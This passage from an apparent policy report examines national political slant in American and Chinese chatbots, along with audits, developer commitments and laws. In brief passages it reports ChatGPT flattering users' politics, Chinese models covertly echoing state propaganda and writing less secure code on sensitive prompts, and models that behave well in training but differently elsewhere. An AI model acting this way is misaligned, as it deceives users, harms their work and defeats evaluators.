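Critics of such efforts point out that no standpoint is neutral. Vals AI measured Chinese models against a Western liberal-democratic standard, and an auditor in Beijing would choose a different neutral point. A company that promises neutrality may be presenting its own assumptions as neutral. This is a good reason to be modest about promising neutrality, but developers can fix many faults without it. If a model calls the same election free in Chinese and rigged in English, at least one answer needs correcting, and the developer can find out which by checking how the election was run.

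Correcting a foreign slant may also replace it with a domestic one. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on subjects that Chinese authorities censor and named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Such retraining can restore missing facts about Tiananmen, but it doesn't address omissions about American wars. American companies also have a political incentive to remove Beijing's slant and little incentive to look for Washington's. A developer can reduce this risk by adding the facts the model left out without adding a verdict. It can also publish its retraining examples and pay reviewers in countries such as Kenya and Brazil to criticize them. Those reviewers will have their own views, but they are more likely to notice assumptions that Americans and Chinese take for granted.

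Users can also check an answer in a minute if they have ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Wikipedia on the same phone, which is one reason not to treat every slanted sentence as urgent. But checking protects only people who suspect a problem, and in the persuasion experiments people seemed unable to notice when a chatbot's claims were false. It also works less well where American services face restrictions, as in Belarus, and a second chatbot may repeat the error if it was trained on the same text.

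The most practical objection to preventing the effect is that it is unproven, so a developer might spend money on a problem that doesn't exist. How much this matters depends on the remedy. Correcting a false statement about Taiwan takes little work and helps users even if the statement would never have changed their attitudes. A ban on DeepSeek would harm a student in Nairobi who uses it as a free tutor, so a government should have much stronger evidence that the chatbot changes attitudes before banning it for that reason.

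Prevention can also become paternalistic. A student who asks for a debating-club speech in favor of Chinese loans should get a one-sided speech. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns about models that privately decide what people "really" want. According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." A chatbot that quietly added Washington's objections to the student's speech would also be substituting its judgment for hers, though the passage isn't about foreign affairs.

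### Countries that build neither system

To people in Kenya, Pakistan or Brazil, American and Chinese chatbots are both foreign, and so are the companies that would correct the chatbots. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Chatbots as Digital Diplomats*, an essay by an international relations student in Islamabad, describes American chatbots as a kind of diplomatic presence. In countries where officials are slow or distrusted, people may prefer a chatbot's clear, immediate answers. The essay argues that if they ask whether their government's media restrictions are justified, the answer will treat Western liberal ideas as common sense and local traditions as deviations that need explaining.

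The essay doesn't cite a study of users, but it is consistent with Haslett and colleagues' finding that both American and Chinese models answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. It suggests public funding for local AI, and notices on political subjects about how little the model knows of the local context, rather than a ban on the chatbots.

Locally built chatbots have advantages. A Kenyan developer can train a model on Kenyan newspapers and court rulings, and test it in Swahili. Kenyan journalists and judges can also put pressure on a company in Nairobi more easily than on one in Hangzhou or San Francisco. But someone has to decide what counts as a local value, and a government that restricts the press would want a chatbot that calls the restrictions reasonable.

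Developers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 to build a chatbot for local languages in Uganda. The chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softens criticism of Uganda's government, according to a China Media Project report described in Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The softened criticism could come from Qwen, if Alibaba trained it to be cautious about governments in general, or from choices made in Uganda.

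Few countries can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so a local system usually starts from a foreign one. Qwen models were the base for 39 percent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, report more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Local developers can still choose which foreign model to start from and what to change.

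A cheaper first step would be to write local tests. A university in Nairobi could draft 200 questions about railway debt, American military cooperation and trade with both countries, then publish the chatbots' answers in English and Swahili every few months. It would not need to train a model, and the results could inform the notices that the essay proposes. A useful notice would identify the affected subjects and which way the answers lean, since warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive only when they named the direction of the bias.

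### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The model can adapt its tone to the conversation, but its account of the facts shouldn't "quietly drift" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). ChatGPT isn't supposed to describe Beijing more favorably just because a user in Brazil sounds fond of it. But *AI Pandering* found that ChatGPT often did adjust to simulated users' politics.

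On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as reorganized around five values. The new version keeps the objectivity default, and the model still shouldn't adopt a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new version.

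OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. System messages are standing instructions that the company sends to the model along with the user's question. The promise rules out a hidden order to praise Washington in ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover unintended slant, such as slant from training text. It also doesn't stop another company from building an app on the same model and telling it to take a side.

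Anthropic has put more emphasis on measurement. It gives Claude standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, Fortune (2025) reported. The instructions also include passing the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description. To test this, Anthropic asks a model to argue opposite sides of the same question and compares the two answers. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model is asked for one argument that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens health care and another that it weakens it. A model scores poorly if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025, Anthropic published the scores for its own model and four competitors.

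| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports that by April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) extends the goal of accurate and balanced answers to major elections around the world.

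A model can do well on questions like the one about health insurance and still favor a country. Osmonbekov contrasts Anthropic's 94 percent with a finding by Waight and colleagues that an older model, Claude 3 Opus, gave its friendlier answer about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88.2 percent of the time. The two figures come from different models and tests, so they don't contradict each other. A company's model can treat American conservatives and liberals equally well even if the company hasn't checked whether the model describes Xi Jinping the same way in two languages.

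Anthropic's method could be adapted to find national slant. An auditor could ask a model to argue that American naval patrols in the South China Sea make the region safer, then that they make it more dangerous, and then repeat both requests for Chinese patrols. If the model argues both sides well for the American patrols but writes a weak defense of the Chinese ones, it may have a pro-American slant. The defense could also be weak because there is less to be said for the Chinese patrols, so someone would still have to check the arguments.

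DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral don't seem to have published anything comparable to the Model Spec on political questions. For the Chinese companies, the closest equivalent is the state's content rules, which require loyalty instead of balance on some subjects. Mistral's models have done reasonably well in some audits, but users have fewer published commitments to hold the company to.

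### Methods of reducing slant

Comparing a chatbot's answers across languages is probably the cheapest method. *Model Audit* now uses six models to judge whether the Chinese or the English answer is friendlier to its subject. A developer could run this check before every release and send the pairs that differ most to people who know the subject. It shouldn't simply average the two answers, because one may be right.

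A language check won't detect a slant that is equal in every language, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's nearly was. Five of the six judges are American and one is Chinese, so they may share some assumptions. Counting refusals alone can also mislead. In tests quoted by Willison (2024), Qwen 2 refused far less often in Chinese than in English, but the replies varied wildly in tone and sometimes included nationalist propaganda.

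Filtering training data would address the problem nearer its source. Most copies of state wording are on pages outside government websites, so a developer would have to search for the wording itself rather than just block those sites. Zuckerman notes in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* that models became more capable by learning from huge collections of text instead of small, carefully chosen ones, so developers are reluctant to throw text away. A model trained without Chinese state media would also be bad at explaining Beijing's views. Removing duplicates, or labeling the source during training, might keep the information while reducing its influence. Developers should apply the same rule to every government's media, including American broadcasters such as Voice of America.

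Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on new examples, has had better-documented results. In 2024, the tester quoted by Willison found little or no sign of Chinese censorship in several fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2. Two years later, Ozerov tested more thoroughly and found that some fine-tuned Qwen models leaned less toward China than the originals and endorsed official positions less often, but that the original lean "can still creep out."

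A developer might fine-tune Qwen to give better answers about Tiananmen and Xinjiang, but users will ask about thousands of other things, and the model may fall back on its earlier training. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own models, which can behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A developer should therefore test a fine-tuned model on subjects and in languages that were not part of the retraining. The software a model runs in can also affect its answers. Ozerov found that Chinese models typically refused less and leaned less toward China when they ran inside software for coding agents, even though that software wasn't designed to change their politics. A company that tests only the coding agent could underestimate the slant in its chatbot.

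Retrieval from varied sources means having the chatbot search for current documents and base its answer on them. For a question about railway debt, it could use the loan agreement, a Kenyan newspaper, a Chinese official statement and an outside economist's analysis. The main benefit is that the user can see where each claim came from, which partly answers the objection about hidden sources. But the model still chooses and summarizes the documents, so it can produce a slanted answer from a balanced set. A search that favors free articles will also return more state media and fewer paywalled newspapers.

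When a developer can't or won't let a chatbot answer fully, the chatbot should tell the user that its answer is restricted and why. DeepSeek could state that Chinese law limits what it can say about a subject. Osmonbekov reports that Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for flyers criticizing Cambodia's king, and that its reasoning in most refusals of this kind cited local criminal laws or bans on insulting the monarch. A user in Australia, where the tests took place, should at least learn that a foreign law is the reason. Such notices show users that something has been left out. Chinese companies may not be free to use them, since blaming the law draws attention to the censorship.

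Published audits let outsiders check these promises. OpenAI has released a set of tests based on the Model Spec, and Anthropic has released its even-handedness test as open-source software, so researchers in other countries could add questions about China and the United States. Developers can train their models to pass a public test, so auditors should keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and publish them with the answers after the test.

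No study seems to have tested whether any of these methods changes users' attitudes toward a country.

### What the law requires or forbids

European and American rules mostly address other problems.

| Rule or proposal | Who must follow it | Does it address national slant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU | Only in extreme cases |
| American procurement order | Federal agencies, and through them their suppliers | Partly, if slant makes answers false or ideological |
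| House chairs' recommendations | Nobody, unless Congress or the government adopts them | Partly, for Chinese models only |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

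An ordinary national slant would probably not meet these conditions. It may be unintentional, and a slightly warmer opinion of China is neither a decision nor a significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply if a company secretly instructed a chatbot to deceive voters before a referendum. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary could show how much they took from state websites, but not how much state wording came from other pages.

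In the United States, a 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only "unbiased" and "truth-seeking" language models. It applies only to these agencies, but the changes companies make for them will probably reach public products too, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*. The order calls for models that are factually accurate and do not favor ideological dogmas. Its main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a subject of domestic dispute in America.

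A model that repeated the Chinese government's false claims would presumably fail the order's accuracy requirement. But the order has no test for slant toward the United States, and a government buying AI for its own staff has little reason to add one. A law requiring neutrality from every public chatbot would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate what private companies publish.

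The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), released in November by the chairs of two House committees, covers Chinese models in American companies, concentrating on where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies acquired them. Its five findings concern how widespread the models are, why companies choose them, whether Chinese developers copied American models' capabilities, Beijing's effort to make other countries dependent, and security. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the security finding includes evidence that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject, which is a way politics can affect a model's work without changing anyone's opinion.

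The Select Committee listed slanted answers as a separate finding in its earlier report on DeepSeek. It said the company covertly manipulates results to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In July 2026, the State Department also said that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

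Of the chairs' 12 recommendations, the most relevant to slant are systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for tracing a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That ban would do little to change the answers people get when they ask about the news at home, and the proposed American open-weight alternative could have an American slant.

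The tracing rules would address a gap in what users know. Bot Mutiny reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Disclosure would let users consider a model's origin, though the label experiment suggests that many wouldn't argue back more than they do now.

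A separate bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such a campaign could lower opinion of China whatever the chatbots say. It also wouldn't inform Americans about slant in the chatbots most of them use.

Countries other than China and the United States could set more even-handed rules when they buy chatbots. If Kenya's education ministry bought one for schools, it could require any supplier to name the underlying model and publish results from testing it in English and Swahili on questions about China, the United States and Kenya. Chinese and American companies could both meet those terms, and students would learn whose model they were using.
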